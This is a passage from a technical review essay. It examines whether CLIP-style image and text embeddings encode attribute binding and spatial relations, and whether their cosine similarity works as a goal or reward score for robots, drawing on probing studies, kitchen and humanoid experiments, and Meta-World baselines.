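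*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) gives a similar warning about DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. In the paper's test scenes, a baseline that assumes every combination of the features present exists as an object is right 71.9% of the time. Linear probes did worst at reading feature pairings from DINOv2's summary vector, while quadratic probes, which can use products of two coordinates, did almost as well as deep networks. If CLIP's image embedding is similar, linear probes understate what it contains, but cosine similarity is also linear and could not use the information those probes miss.

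A search task is harder to pass with a mere list. The picture shows many green spheres and red cubes, and the question is whether it also contains one red sphere, which would add no new colour or shape. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings answered correctly more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene. Matching the same pictures to captions stayed at chance. (Exact counts would also give the red sphere away, since there would be one more red thing than there are cubes, but it is hard to believe that CLIP counts 35 objects that precisely.)

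Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked for the reason the probes succeed. They found that the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. Such sums explain about 90% of the variation in CLIP's text embeddings and 75% in its image embeddings of the coloured animals. Write the vector for a red cube as a part for "red", a part for "cube" and a remainder $r$ that belongs to the combination. When the colours of a red cube and a blue ball change places, the parts for single concepts cancel, as they do in Kang and colleagues' proof, and the embedding changes by

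$$r_{\text{red cube}}+r_{\text{blue ball}}-r_{\text{blue cube}}-r_{\text{red ball}}$$

All the information about binding is in these remainders. Uselis and colleagues could not find a simple rule that produces them. A small neural network given an object's colour and shape failed to predict its vector. Each coloured object seems to have its own remainder, like an entry in a list. Nothing in CLIP's training makes the image encoder's remainders match the text encoder's, so the pairings are distinguishable within each encoder's vectors but not from the cosine between an image vector and a text vector.

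After they replaced each image embedding of the coloured animals with a sum of average object vectors, probes still identified the objects 98% of the time for CLIP. Accuracy was also 90% for a baseline labelled "random", apparently an encoder with untrained weights. This baseline is a reason for caution about the CLIP result, because a large vector retains a lot about simple synthetic pictures even without training.

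### One matrix between the two embeddings

If the two encoders store the pairings in different directions, a rotation of one embedding might line them up. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with a method they call LABCLIP, which inserts a single matrix $A$ into the score:

$$s(I,T)=x\cdot(Ay)$$

For the larger CLIP model, $A$ has about 590,000 entries. It starts as the identity matrix, which leaves CLIP's scores unchanged. Training then adjusts it with the usual contrastive loss while both encoders stay frozen. Each batch includes captions with swapped colours as hard negatives.

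In the earlier example, both captions get the same score against each picture. The pictures are $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.8,\,0)$, and the captions are $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$ and $(0.8,\,0,\,-0.6)$. If $A$ swaps the second and third coordinates of each caption, the correct pairs score 1.00 and 0.96, and the wrong pairs score 0.28 and 0.

If the captions had shared one vector, no matrix could have separated them, because equal inputs give equal outputs. LABCLIP's success, in the last column of the table, therefore shows that CLIP's embeddings distinguish the colour pairings in these scenes. In a harder test, LABCLIP had to find the right caption among all those in the dataset, and on PUG:SPARE it ranked that caption first 90% of the time, up from 6%. Re-projecting CLIP's embeddings was enough for coloured objects in a small synthetic world, although Kang and colleagues had argued that it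 would still leave a space without the desired properties.

The evidence for a bad angle comes from the probes' weights, which point in the direction that separates the colours. The cosine between the image weights and the text weights was only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three datasets. Multiplying by $A$ raised it to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65.

However, $A$ can change a vector's length as well as its direction. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the text embeddings of original and swapped captions, and found them much further apart after the map than before. So the map lengthened $y_1-y_2$ as well as changing $\theta$, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of CLIP's failure comes from the length and how much from the angle.

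The map did not learn a general rule either. The test scenes contain new pairs of coloured objects, but each object in a pair also appears in the training scenes. In Lewis and colleagues' version of the test, some coloured objects, such as brown cubes, never appear in training. LABCLIP scored 1.29% on that version, compared with 94.3% when the data was reshuffled so that every coloured object appeared in training. This result would be expected if each encoder had its own list of coloured objects and $A$ could match only the entries seen in training.

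On photographs the gains are smaller and harder to interpret. After training on COCO with shuffled captions, LABCLIP raised the smaller CLIP from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute cases and from 63% to 82% on its relation cases. It also raised the score from 62% to 74% on the swapped captions of SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions read fluently. Part of these gains may arise because a map trained on shuffled captions can learn to give odd sentences a low score whatever the picture shows. Trained without the shuffled captions, LABCLIP scored 59% on the relation cases, slightly worse than plain CLIP. The map also reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of recognising single objects, from 56% to 46%.

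### Matching phrases to parts of the picture

Another group left the embeddings as they were and changed what the encoders receive. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025), in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, introduced the method, and Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, used it to diagnose where CLIP-style encoders fail. It has four steps:

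1. Cut the picture into overlapping crops of six sizes and shapes, 270 in all, and enlarge each to the encoder's normal input size.
2. Split the caption into phrases. "A black cat and a white dog" gives "black cat", "white dog" and the full caption.
3. Encode every crop and every phrase with the frozen encoders, and find the crop with the highest cosine for each phrase.
4. Average these highest cosines.

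With $c_i$ for the embedding of crop $i$ and $t_j$ for that of phrase $j$, the score for $M$ phrases is

$$\text{Sim}(I,T)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\;c_i\cdot t_j$$

The test set, BiSCoR-Ctrl, has 1,000 groups of two pictures and two captions for each of four properties: colour, material, size and quantity. The captions swap the property between objects, as in "a large cube and a small cylinder" and "a small cube and a large cylinder". A graphics program renders the second picture from the same scene with only that change. The table gives group scores in percent, first with the ordinary cosine and then with crops and phrases. Random scoring gives 16.7%.

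| Encoder | Average of all four | Colour | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 → 24.9 | 1.5 → 76.5 | 0.7 → 15.7 | 0.2 → 4.7 |
| Perception Encoder | 8.5 → 44.7 | 5.9 → 91.3 | 7.7 → 55.5 | 10.9 → 16.9 |
| Perception Encoder, giant | 3.8 → 52.9 | 5.8 → 97.4 | 2.6 → 92.1 | 1.0 → 6.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.5 → 47.6 | 3.7 → 94.9 | 1.5 → 68.3 | 9.6 → 7.1 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 4.8 → 56.4 | 6.0 → 96.2 | 2.4 → 91.7 | 6.6 → 18.1 |

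Results for colour improved greatly without any change to the encoders' weights. Phrases from an off-the-shelf grammar parser worked about as well as phrases built from the scene data, so the gain doesn't depend on perfect phrases. Miranda and colleagues conclude that the usual cosine similarity leaves information in the encoders unused.

It is less clear which information survives. Cropping already ties each colour to its object. A crop that contains only the red cube has one colour and one shape, so even an encoder that treated every picture as a bag of concepts would match it to "red cube" rather than "blue cube". The test shows that the encoders recognise a coloured object when it is alone, but it leaves open whether the embedding of the whole picture records which object had which colour. An ablation in the 2025 paper fits this reading. When CLIP scored the phrases against the uncropped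 picture, its group score for colour was 1.1, no better than its ordinary score of 1.2. With crops, it was 74.9.

Cropping removes information about size. A small cube that fills its crop looks like a large cube after enlargement, as Miranda and colleagues noticed when they inspected the failures. The best score in the size column, 18.1, is barely above chance, and the smaller SigLIP 2 did worse with crops than without. Gains on quantities were also small.

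Spatial relations suffer in the same way, because a relation between two objects is in neither object's crop. Suppose the method splits "block left of bowl" into "block", "bowl" and the full caption, with embedding $y_1$, and treats "bowl left of block", with embedding $y_2$, likewise. The single nouns find the same crops in both cases and cancel, which leaves

$$\text{Sim}(I,T_1)-\text{Sim}(I,T_2)=\tfrac13\Big(\max_i\,c_i\cdot y_1-\max_i\,c_i\cdot y_2\Big)$$

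This is the old comparison between two full captions, at a third of its size. In practice the method often doesn't split such captions. Many Winoground captions have the form "a snake eats a bird", and for these the method scores only the full caption. On the 171 Winoground sets that earlier researchers judged to be fair tests of word order, the method lowered CLIP's group score from 9.4 to 8.8 and raised the giant SigLIP 2's from 15.2 to 18.1. On BiVLC, a benchmark of photographs and generated pictures with longer captions, the giant SigLIP 2's score on the swapped captions rose from 7.8 to 29.8.

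### The same transformer on patches and on pooled vectors

The 2026 paper's second experiment avoids the objection about crops by running the frozen encoders once on each whole picture and caption. A four-layer transformer with 13.3 million parameters, about 9% of CLIP's size, then computes a score from all the patch and word vectors together. Miranda and colleagues trained it on ordinary COCO pairs and, as a control, trained the same transformer on only the two pooled embeddings.

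| Score | BiSCoR-Ctrl, group score | BiVLC swaps, group score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, cosine | 1.4 | 13.7 |
| CLIP, transformer on pooled embeddings | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| CLIP, transformer on patches and words | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| Perception Encoder, cosine | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| Perception Encoder, transformer on pooled embeddings | 1.9 | 15.6 |
| Perception Encoder, transformer on patches and words | 30.0 | 33.7 |

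The control is informative because the same extra computation gained almost nothing after pooling but a good deal before it, even on synthetic scenes unlike the training photographs. Retraining the encoders on the same photographs did not change the synthetic scores. The one flaw in the comparison is that, for CLIP, the patch and word vectors came from the second-to-last layer and the pooled embeddings from the last.

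The gains are again mostly in colour. When the comparison used patches and words, CLIP reached a group score of 49.5 for colour, but 1.6 for size and 0.1 for material. Perception Encoder reached 72.4 for colour, 19.8 for size and 15.8 for material.

The control seems to contradict LABCLIP, which recovered colour pairings from pooled embeddings using only a matrix, but the difference probably comes from the training data. LABCLIP trained and tested on the same kind of synthetic scene, and every coloured object appeared in training, while the transformer was trained on photographs and tested on rendered shapes. The two results are consistent if pooled embeddings contain the pairings in a form that a scorer has to relearn for each set of objects, while patches and words hold them in a form that transfers to new objects.

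There is good evidence that the information survives in the patch and word vectors. A cosine score uses only the pooled embeddings, where the claim holds for coloured objects that the scorer has seen before.

### Left and right

Koishigarina and colleagues also tested LABCLIP on What's Up, a set of photographs of a mug on, under, left of or right of a table. A map trained only on colours and nouns left CLIP at 31%, against 25% for guessing, so learning to bind colours to nouns did not help with position. When they trained the map on half of the photographs and tested it on the rest, it reached 54%. Pooled embeddings therefore contain some usable information about position. But the captions in What's Up differ in their prepositions rather than their word order, and the objects in the test half may well have appeared in the training half.

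The object vectors of Uselis and colleagues also hint that spatial information survives in the image embeddings. When they estimated separate vectors for each animal in the first and second place in the scene, the sums explained 84% of the variation in the embeddings instead of 75%. The order can only matter if it corresponds to something visible, most likely the side on which the animal stands.

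The evidence from patches is stronger. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on patch vectors from the image encoders of Gemma 3 and Qwen2-VL, two models that answer questions about pictures. The probes could detect whether a coloured square was, say, first or second from the left, even for squares at the same place in the frame. But a probe trained on one layout failed on another, so it relied partly on absolute position.

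The closest approach to a direct test came in October 2026. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, compared CLIP's usual score with one that they compute from the same frozen encoder without any training. Their method encodes each content word of the caption separately, measures its similarity to every patch, and finds the centre of the patches that match it best. With $c_s$ and $c_o$ for the centres of the subject and the object, and $\mathbf e$ for a unit vector in the direction that the relation names, the score is

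$$D=\mathbf e\cdot(c_s-c_o)$$

Suppose the block's centre is 0.3 of the way across the picture from the left edge, and the bowl's is 0.7. For "left of", $\mathbf e$ points left, so "block left of bowl" scores 0.4 and "bowl left of block" scores −0.4.

On ARO's left-right cases, the ordinary cosine was right 49.6% of the time for CLIP and 50.0% for SigLIP 2. With an unrelated picture in place of the right one, the figures were 49.7% and 50.5%, so the right picture did not help. NegCLIP, which is CLIP fine-tuned on the same kind of shuffled captions as LABCLIP, scored 50.3%, which suggests that LABCLIP's gain on ARO's relations may not extend to left and right. Li and colleagues report that the score from object centres did substantially better across several families of encoders and matched chat models using a small fraction of the computation.

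They also found that swapping subject and object in the captions changed the text embedding in both encoders. Exact ties never occurred, but the choices were still no better than guesses. The formula for $e$ predicts this when $y_1-y_2$ is nonzero but points in a useless direction.

The centre method's success shows less about the embeddings than Li and colleagues suggest. The coordinates of the patches come from the grid, and a parser works out from the caption which noun is the subject and what "left of" means. The encoder only has to distinguish patches that look like a block from patches that look like a bowl. An image encoder that recorded nothing about layout could still pass if its patch vectors differed between the objects. So the experiment shows that directions can be worked out from frozen patches with little extra processing, but it does not test the pooled embedding.

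Garg and Shani's finding that the pooled text vector loses most of the relation is evidence against this view, but their test of word order is open to challenge. The probe that scored 57.4% had to classify a sentence as the original or the swapped version, and nothing in the sentence itself shows which it is. The probe therefore needed both the order of the nouns and information about which order is usual for them, learned from about 1,000 pairs of training captions. Garg and Shani treat the result as an upper limit on how much order the vector encodes, but it could also be too low, because the probe might fail to learn which order is usual even if the vector records the order faithfully. Koishigarina and colleagues set an easier task, with one probe per object and a vocabulary of three shapes or a few dozen animals.

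### Why a successful probe does not repair a goal score

A probe can use whatever direction $w$ best separates finished from unfinished states, while a robot's goal score has to use the goal sentence's embedding $g$. In the colour experiments, the cosines between the corresponding directions were between 0.09 and 0.20, so even there the score left out most of the difference a probe could detect.

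Using the probe means replacing $g$ with $w$, which requires labelled images of success and failure for the task. The result is a trained classifier rather than a score that works from a sentence alone. A matrix like LABCLIP's could serve many tasks, but the brown cubes suggest that it would fail on objects missing from its training data. The crop method needs no training, but it requires 270 passes through the image encoder for every camera frame and discards the relation between crops. The centre method suits goals such as "the block is left of the bowl", but it has no obvious counterpart for "the drawer is fully open", where there is only one object to find.

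If the main problem is that the text and image encoders are misaligned, a photograph of the goal should work better than a sentence describing it, because the same encoder then produces both embeddings and represents layout the same way in each. But if the image embedding itself hardly changes when the objects swap places, a photograph will not help much either.

### The experiment that would decide

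The missing experiment would apply Koishigarina and colleagues' probe to swapped positions instead of swapped colours. It needs many pairs of photographs from a fixed camera, with the block on the left and the bowl on the right in one photograph and the two swapped in the other. A linear probe would predict which object is on the left from the pooled image embedding, and the test pairs must contain objects absent from its training data. An untrained encoder of the same design should be tested the same way, because the random baseline did so well on the coloured animals.

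If the probe fails on the pooled embeddings but succeeds on the patch vectors, pooling has lost the arrangement, and the first view is right about the image side. If the probe succeeds on the pooled embeddings for new objects while the cosine stays at chance, the information survives and the comparison ignores it. If it succeeds only for familiar objects, the image embedding stores arrangements as a list of separate cases, as it appears to do with colours, and no single matrix could align it with the text for objects outside that list.

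Local matching should be tested on the same photographs with and without giving the scorer the patch coordinates. Only the test without them shows whether the patch vectors themselves encode position. The photographs and their captions would also give $\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$, $\lVert y_1-y_2\rVert$ and $\theta$ directly. $\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$ should be compared with how far the embedding moves when only the lighting changes, since a robot's camera will record both kinds of change.

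## The view that similarity is a usable goal score for large visible changes

A similarity score that misses the difference between left and right may still distinguish an open microwave from a closed one. Several robotics groups have used frozen encoders on that assumption. They argue that many goals change the image greatly and do not depend on word order or exact position, and that the plain similarity score works for such goals and requires few resources.

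A frozen encoder needs only a sentence or a picture to score a goal. A hand-written reward often needs the exact positions of objects, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen, and a learned reward needs people to label or compare recorded attempts. Zhang and colleagues report that the encoder takes 5 milliseconds per frame, fast enough to score every frame while a robot learns. A method that first has a model write a caption takes about 2 seconds, and it ordered the stages of simulated tasks slightly less well. Zhang and colleagues also report faster learning, but their robots received the similarity score in addition to a hand-written reward, so this result doesn't show that the score can replace one.

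The view rests mainly on two studies, from 2022 and 2023. Both are dated, but researchers still use their formulas as the standard baseline.

### Finding the open door in a simulated kitchen

Cui and colleagues tested the goal score in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. They collected camera images from many attempts at each task, adding noise to the trained robots' actions so that some attempts failed. They then ranked the images by goal score and measured what share of the top 25 showed the task completed.

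They compared the raw score with the change score, which first subtracts the embedding of the starting state from both sides of the comparison. The change score worked better with goal pictures. With sentences, the Euclidean distance between the two changes gave the best separation. The table shows CLIP's results, in percent, when the collection contained attempts at only one task.

| Task | Random choice | Picture of the same scene | Internet picture | Drawing | Sentence |
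|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner knob 2 | 4.9 | 100 | 13.3 | 23 | 0 |
| Burner knob 3 | 10.9 | 98 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 0 |
| Left door | 5.7 | 91 | 77 | 98 | 8 |
| Right door | 5.3 | 100 | 83.7 | 0 | 46 |
| Sliding door | 33.4 | 62 | 80.3 | 49 | 4 |
| Microwave | 8.0 | 94 | 92 | 57 | 1 |
| Average | 11.4 | 90.8 | 60.7 | 41.9 | 9.8 |

The results with internet pictures as goals support limiting the claim to large changes. CLIP averaged 83% on the three doors and the microwave, but 16% on the knobs. A photograph of someone else's open microwave was enough to find the robot's open microwave, so nobody had to open it beforehand to make a goal picture. Sentence goals did slightly worse than random choice on average, and most of their successes came from one door.

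A harder test pooled the attempts at all the tasks, so picking the right attempt also meant picking the right appliance. Pictures of the same scene reached 77.3%, internet pictures 37.0% and drawings 16.7%. Sentences scored zero on every task. The result for internet pictures is still about fourteen times the rate of random choice.

Cui and colleagues also used the score as a reward. A robot learned from recorded attempts, with internet pictures as goals, and reached about 91% of an expert's return when the goal pictures matched well. Copying the recordings without the score reached 81%, so the score helped, but most of the return was achievable from the recordings alone.

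The change score can show which change is under way long before it shows that the change is complete, which is a problem for goals such as "fully open". Cosine ignores length, so it measures whether the embedding has moved in the right direction but not how far. Suppose opening a door moves the embedding along a straight line towards the goal, while the arm and its shadow add a small, constant movement at right angles to that line. If the full opening moves the embedding ten times as far as the arm and shadow do, a half-open door scores 0.98 and a fully open one 0.995. These numbers are invented, but the curve always flattens like this once the door accounts for most of the change.

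Cui and colleagues found a similar difficulty with furniture assembly. They plotted the similarity to each intermediate step as a simulated table was assembled, and the curves did not clearly show when each step was finished.

### What a goal picture avoids

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with subgoals, gives one cosine formula for both kinds of goal, since an encoder turns either into a vector. In the kitchen, though, the two kinds performed very differently. Pictures of the same scene found the turned knobs at least 98% of the time, while sentences never did. The camera images were the same in both cases, so the image embeddings must have differed between success and failure, and the direction that the sentences supplied must have missed the difference. (The embeddings may have registered the arm's final pose as well as the knob. Cui and colleagues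 note that their method often requires removing the arm from view.)

A little algebra shows why a picture is safer. Let $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ again be the embeddings of a state that meets the goal and one that nearly does. If the goal picture has the same embedding as the success state, the margin under the raw score is

$$m=x^{+}\cdot x^{+}-x^{-}\cdot x^{+}=1-x^{+}\cdot x^{-}=\tfrac12\,\lVert x^{+}-x^{-}\rVert^{2}$$

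This margin is never negative, and it is positive whenever the two embeddings differ. A sentence with embedding $y$ instead gives the margin $(x^{+}-x^{-})\cdot y$, which can be zero or negative no matter how far apart the two states are.

Using a photograph as the goal also removes the problem of word order. In the earlier example of the block and the bowl, the two captions shared one vector, and the pictures had the embeddings $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.8)$. A goal photograph of the block on the left scores 1 with that arrangement and 0 with the other. The margin is 1 for either goal, compared with 0.2 and −0.2 when the goals were given as sentences.

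Scoring against a goal picture still depends on what the image embedding captures. Another successful state, $x'$, under different lighting scores $1-\tfrac12\lVert x'-x^{+}\rVert^{2}$ against the same goal picture, so a failed state scores higher whenever the lighting moves the embedding further than the failure does.

Using pictures from another scene adds a further difficulty, because the change score assumes that going from closed to open moves the embedding in the same direction in both scenes. Kamath and colleagues tested similar vector arithmetic on photographs of household objects, and it worked far better for colours than for positions. Cui and colleagues likewise limit their method to goals with "salient visual feature changes" that are not about position. This includes opening a microwave but not putting a mug to the left of a plate.

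The goal pictures that worked best came from the robot's own scene, but taking one usually requires a person to do the task first. Cui and colleagues used internet pictures, drawings and sentences to avoid that work.

### The result on real videos

The same study contains a warning about CLIP's image embeddings. Cui and colleagues used Something-Something, a collection of short hand-held videos. They selected clips of people opening things and used frames from the clips as goals. They compared CLIP with two encoders trained on ImageNet pictures without captions: a ResNet trained to name the objects, and MoCo, trained without labels.

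| Clips in the collection | CLIP | ResNet | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of object | 47.1% | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Seven kinds of object | 6.0% | 49.1% | 54.7% |

The paper describes CLIP's results as only marginally better than random choice. The test used no text, so the text encoder cannot be the cause. A shaking camera makes the change score noisier, because subtracting the first frame no longer removes the background, but the other two encoders did much better under the same shaking. In the simulated kitchen, with internet pictures as goals, the order was reversed, and CLIP reached 60.7%, MoCo 43.3% and ResNet 29.9%. Training on captions seems to help an encoder match the same state across different scenes and styles, but it may also make the encoder capture less detail within one scene.

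Robots that use an encoder for perception, rather than for goal scoring, show a similar gap. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) tested encoders on a real two-armed robot with tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a cube inside. The robot succeeded 49.7% of the time with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and 17.0% of the time with CLIP. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found frozen CLIP much worse than frozen DINOv2, although the gap closed when both encoders were trained further on the task. These results don't measure cosine similarity between pooled embeddings, because the robots learn how to interpret the features. They still suggest that someone who already has a goal photograph should consider an encoder trained without text.

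### Eight poses from eight sentences

Sentences worked much better in the second founding study. Rocamonde and colleagues rewarded their simulated humanoid only with the plain cosine similarity. For each of eight poses, they used the first sentence they tried. They trained the robot for 10 million steps, repeated the training four times, and kept the version with the highest CLIP reward. One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

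The robot reached a 100% success rate on five poses: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

This is a harder test than choosing among stored images, because a robot in training searches for whatever raises the score. Over 10 million steps, it would probably have found any wrong pose that scored higher than kneeling. For those five poses, the highest-scoring image the robot found showed the correct pose.

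Rocamonde and colleagues offer two explanations for the three failures. The first is that the robot may be unable to stand on one leg because its simulated feet are round. If so, that failure is not evidence against CLIP. The second is that hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and they suspect that CLIP cannot tell such poses apart. This explanation fits the restriction to large changes, since kneeling and the splits alter the robot's whole outline while crossed arms alter only a small part of it.

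The appearance of the scene mattered too. With the simulator's original colours and textures, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. In a simple game in which a car has to climb a hill, the robot driver also learned from CLIP's score only after the team gave the hill and car realistic textures. *ARM-FM* (2025) used the same kind of reward in MiniGrid, a game of flat coloured squares and triangles, and the player made no progress on any task. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP works best on pictures that resemble its training photographs. But realism alone is not enough, because CLIP did poorly on Cui and colleagues' hand-held videos, which were real footage.

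### Only the largest model taught kneeling

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task with four CLIP models of different sizes. The robot's success rate was 100% with the largest, ViT-bigG-14, and 0% with each of the other three.

To compare the models without relying on robot training alone, they also measured how well each score agreed with a person's labels of which images showed kneeling. Their measure is based on the correlation $\rho$ between the score and the labels, which they show to be

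$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,\big(\bar s_{\text{goal}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of images that show the goal, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score over all the images, and the bracket contains the margin, which is the average score of goal images minus the average score of other images. Dividing the margin by $\sigma$ compares it with how much the score varies overall. A margin of 0.01 can therefore be large enough if little else changes the score, but useless if the camera angle changes it by 0.05.

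Agreement with the labels improved smoothly with model size, but the robot's success rate jumped from 0% to 100% at the last increase in size. A slightly better score can apparently determine whether the robot learns the whole task or nothing. The jump was measured in only two training runs per model, on a single pose.

### What a baseline sentence can remove

Rocamonde and colleagues also tested their baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", which is meant to make the score less sensitive to irrelevant details. Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

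$$R_\alpha=1-\tfrac12\,\big\lVert\,\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,s+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\,\big\rVert^{2}$$

where $\text{proj}_L\,s$ is the point on the line closest to $s$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula becomes easier to read after splitting $s-g$ into a part along the line, of length $a$, and a part $q$ at right angles to it:

$$R_\alpha=1-\tfrac12\Big(a^{2}+(1-\alpha)^{2}\,\lVert q\rVert^{2}\Big)$$

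With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary cosine. As $\alpha$ grows, the part at right angles counts for less, and at $\alpha=1$ it doesn't count at all. The colour of the floor probably belongs mostly to $q$, because both sentences describe the floor equally well.

The risk is that $q$ also contains any part of the goal that the two sentences fail to capture, so Rocamonde and colleagues recommend values between 0 and 1. In the kneeling task, the method improved the score's agreement with human labels, especially for the smaller models. For the three failed poses, a value of 0.2 made little difference, and larger values made the results worse.

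The formula suggests that this is because removing clutter helps only if the line between the two sentence embeddings separates success from failure, and the method adds nothing to either embedding. For the same reason, the method should do little for spatial goals. With "a block and a bowl" as the baseline, the goals "block left of bowl" and "bowl left of block" have nearly the same embedding, so they define nearly the same line.

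### Frozen CLIP as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid poses are a favourable case because the robot's body fills much of the picture and its pose is the goal. In manipulation, the goal concerns an object that may take up a small part of the frame. Recent studies mostly include frozen CLIP as a baseline for their own methods. Three of them, *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) and *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), report results on Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The table gives the robot's success rate in percent with CLIP similarity as the reward.

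| Task | Chen and colleagues | Ni and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 100 | 1.3 | – |
| Sweep Into | 67 | 0 | – |
| Drawer Open | 33 | 0 | – |
| Button Press | – | 20.7 | 59.5 |
| Dial Turn | – | 0 | – |
| Hammer | – | 11.3 | – |
| Peg Insert | – | 0 | – |
| Door Close | – | – | 43.6 |
| Drawer Close | – | – | 69.4 |
| Faucet Close | – | – | 59.6 |
| Window Open | – | – | 26.4 |

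The first two columns disagree sharply on the same three tasks. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues report the best version of the robot saved during training, while Ni and colleagues report the final one. A robot that learns to open the drawer during training and later loses the skill would count as a success only in the first column. Chen and colleagues also ran each task only three times, so their 33% means about one successful run in three. In Ni and colleagues' tests on a real arm, the CLIP-trained robot failed every attempt to open a drawer, turn a dial or hammer.

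Opening a drawer looks like a large visible change, so these results count against the view. Chen and colleagues also tested the score without any learning, by showing CLIP 100 pairs of images per task and checking whether the image closer to the goal scored higher. CLIP was right in 7% of the drawer pairs. An uninformative score would be right about half the time, so CLIP's score must have tended to fall as the drawer opened, because of the drawer itself or something that changed with it. One possible cause is the arm's position, but when Ni and colleagues made the arm transparent in the images they scored, their robot still failed.

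The good results also need careful interpretation. CLIP picked the better image in only 56% of the soccer pairs, yet the robot succeeded in all three soccer runs. The score may handle large differences between images better than the small ones in these pairs, or the robot may need very little guidance for this task.

Liu and colleagues trained their robot on recorded attempts. With rewards from CLIP, its average success rate was 51.7%, compared with 71.0% with rewards from a preference model trained on other Meta-World tasks. CLIP did better than the preference model on closing drawers and faucets. But the average correlation between CLIP's rewards and the simulator's true rewards was −0.06, and for closing the drawer it was −0.15. A robot that learns from recordings can succeed by imitating the good ones, even if its reward is nearly meaningless, so the 51.7% is weak evidence that the score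 works.

They also tried the baseline sentence, which gave 47.3% with $\alpha=1$, but their study includes no value between 0 and 1. Rocamonde and colleagues advise against the extreme setting of $\alpha=1$. Model size may also matter. Chen and colleagues used a ViT-L model for their image pairs, and Rocamonde's humanoid never learned to kneel with a model of that size. All three baselines use CLIP, so they don't show how newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 would do.

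Other robotics papers report similar problems. *Preference VLM* (2025) plotted the cosine reward over an expert's attempt, found that it only partly tracked progress, and called it "often too coarse" for manipulation. *RADAR* (2026) considered CLIP for matching new instructions to stored robot skills but rejected it after preliminary tests because its embeddings depended heavily on the nouns. Instructions to open a box and to close it share a noun, which may partly explain why sentences did so badly in Cui and colleagues' kitchen tests.

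### Poses, movements and the price of asking

Similarity computed from a single image also works better for a state the robot can reach and keep, such as kneeling, than for a sequence of different states, such as running. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MVR* that a robot rewarded for looking like "running" learns to hold the one pose that best matches the word. They use a video encoder instead, as Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had done in *RoboCLIP*. In that earlier work, the robot received one reward at the end of each attempt, based on how similar a video of the whole attempt was to either a sentence or a single demonstration video. With one demonstration from the same simulated kitchen, it learned to move a kettle and to open a hinged door and a sliding door without any other reward.

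Many manipulation goals are states, such as an open door or a cube in a drawer, so most of the view survives this objection. The bigger problem may be that a much more successful method takes less time to train with and costs only slightly more. Ni and colleagues report that an average training run with the CLIP score took 2.6 hours, with no fees for an outside model. An earlier method, which repeatedly asks a large vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal, took 6.7 hours and cost $0.79. Their own method asks such a model to compare short videos and combines the answers with reward code written by a language model. It took 2.2 hours and cost $0.37, and the robot succeeded in 99% of the Meta-World attempts, compared with 4.8% for CLIP. A frozen encoder is still far faster at judging a single frame.

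## The view that a model should examine the attempt and answer a question

A robot's designers can show a model the recorded attempt and ask whether the robot did the task, instead of measuring similarity. This requires a generative vision-language model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3 Flash, that takes images and text together and replies in text. A model used this way is called a success judge. The argument for success judges is that checking "the drawer is fully open" requires looking closely at one part of the image, and an image embedding computed without the instruction is poorly suited to this.

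### How a judge reaches a verdict

A generative model usually uses an image encoder much like CLIP's, and sometimes CLIP's own. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, uses a frozen CLIP encoder that cuts each picture into 576 patches. A small network converts all 576 patch vectors into the format of word vectors, and a language model receives them in one sequence with the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use the encoder's pooled vector.

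In each attention layer, the vector at a word's position draws information from the patches. With $h_i$ for the vector of patch $i$, $u$ for the word's vector, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for learned matrices, the patches contribute

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,Vh_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ \text{proportional to}\ e^{(Qu)\cdot(Kh_i)}$$

SigLIP's pooling also uses a weighted sum, but its query vector is the same for every sentence. Here the weights depend on $u$, so the weights for the word "drawer" can be largest on the patches that show the drawer. Later layers can then relate the information gathered for different words. The model gives its verdict after many such layers, so the verdict doesn't depend on a single comparison between two pooled vectors.

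*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that most current models place the image before the question, and each position draws only on earlier ones. The patch vectors are therefore the same whatever the question is, and no question can recover a detail they lack.

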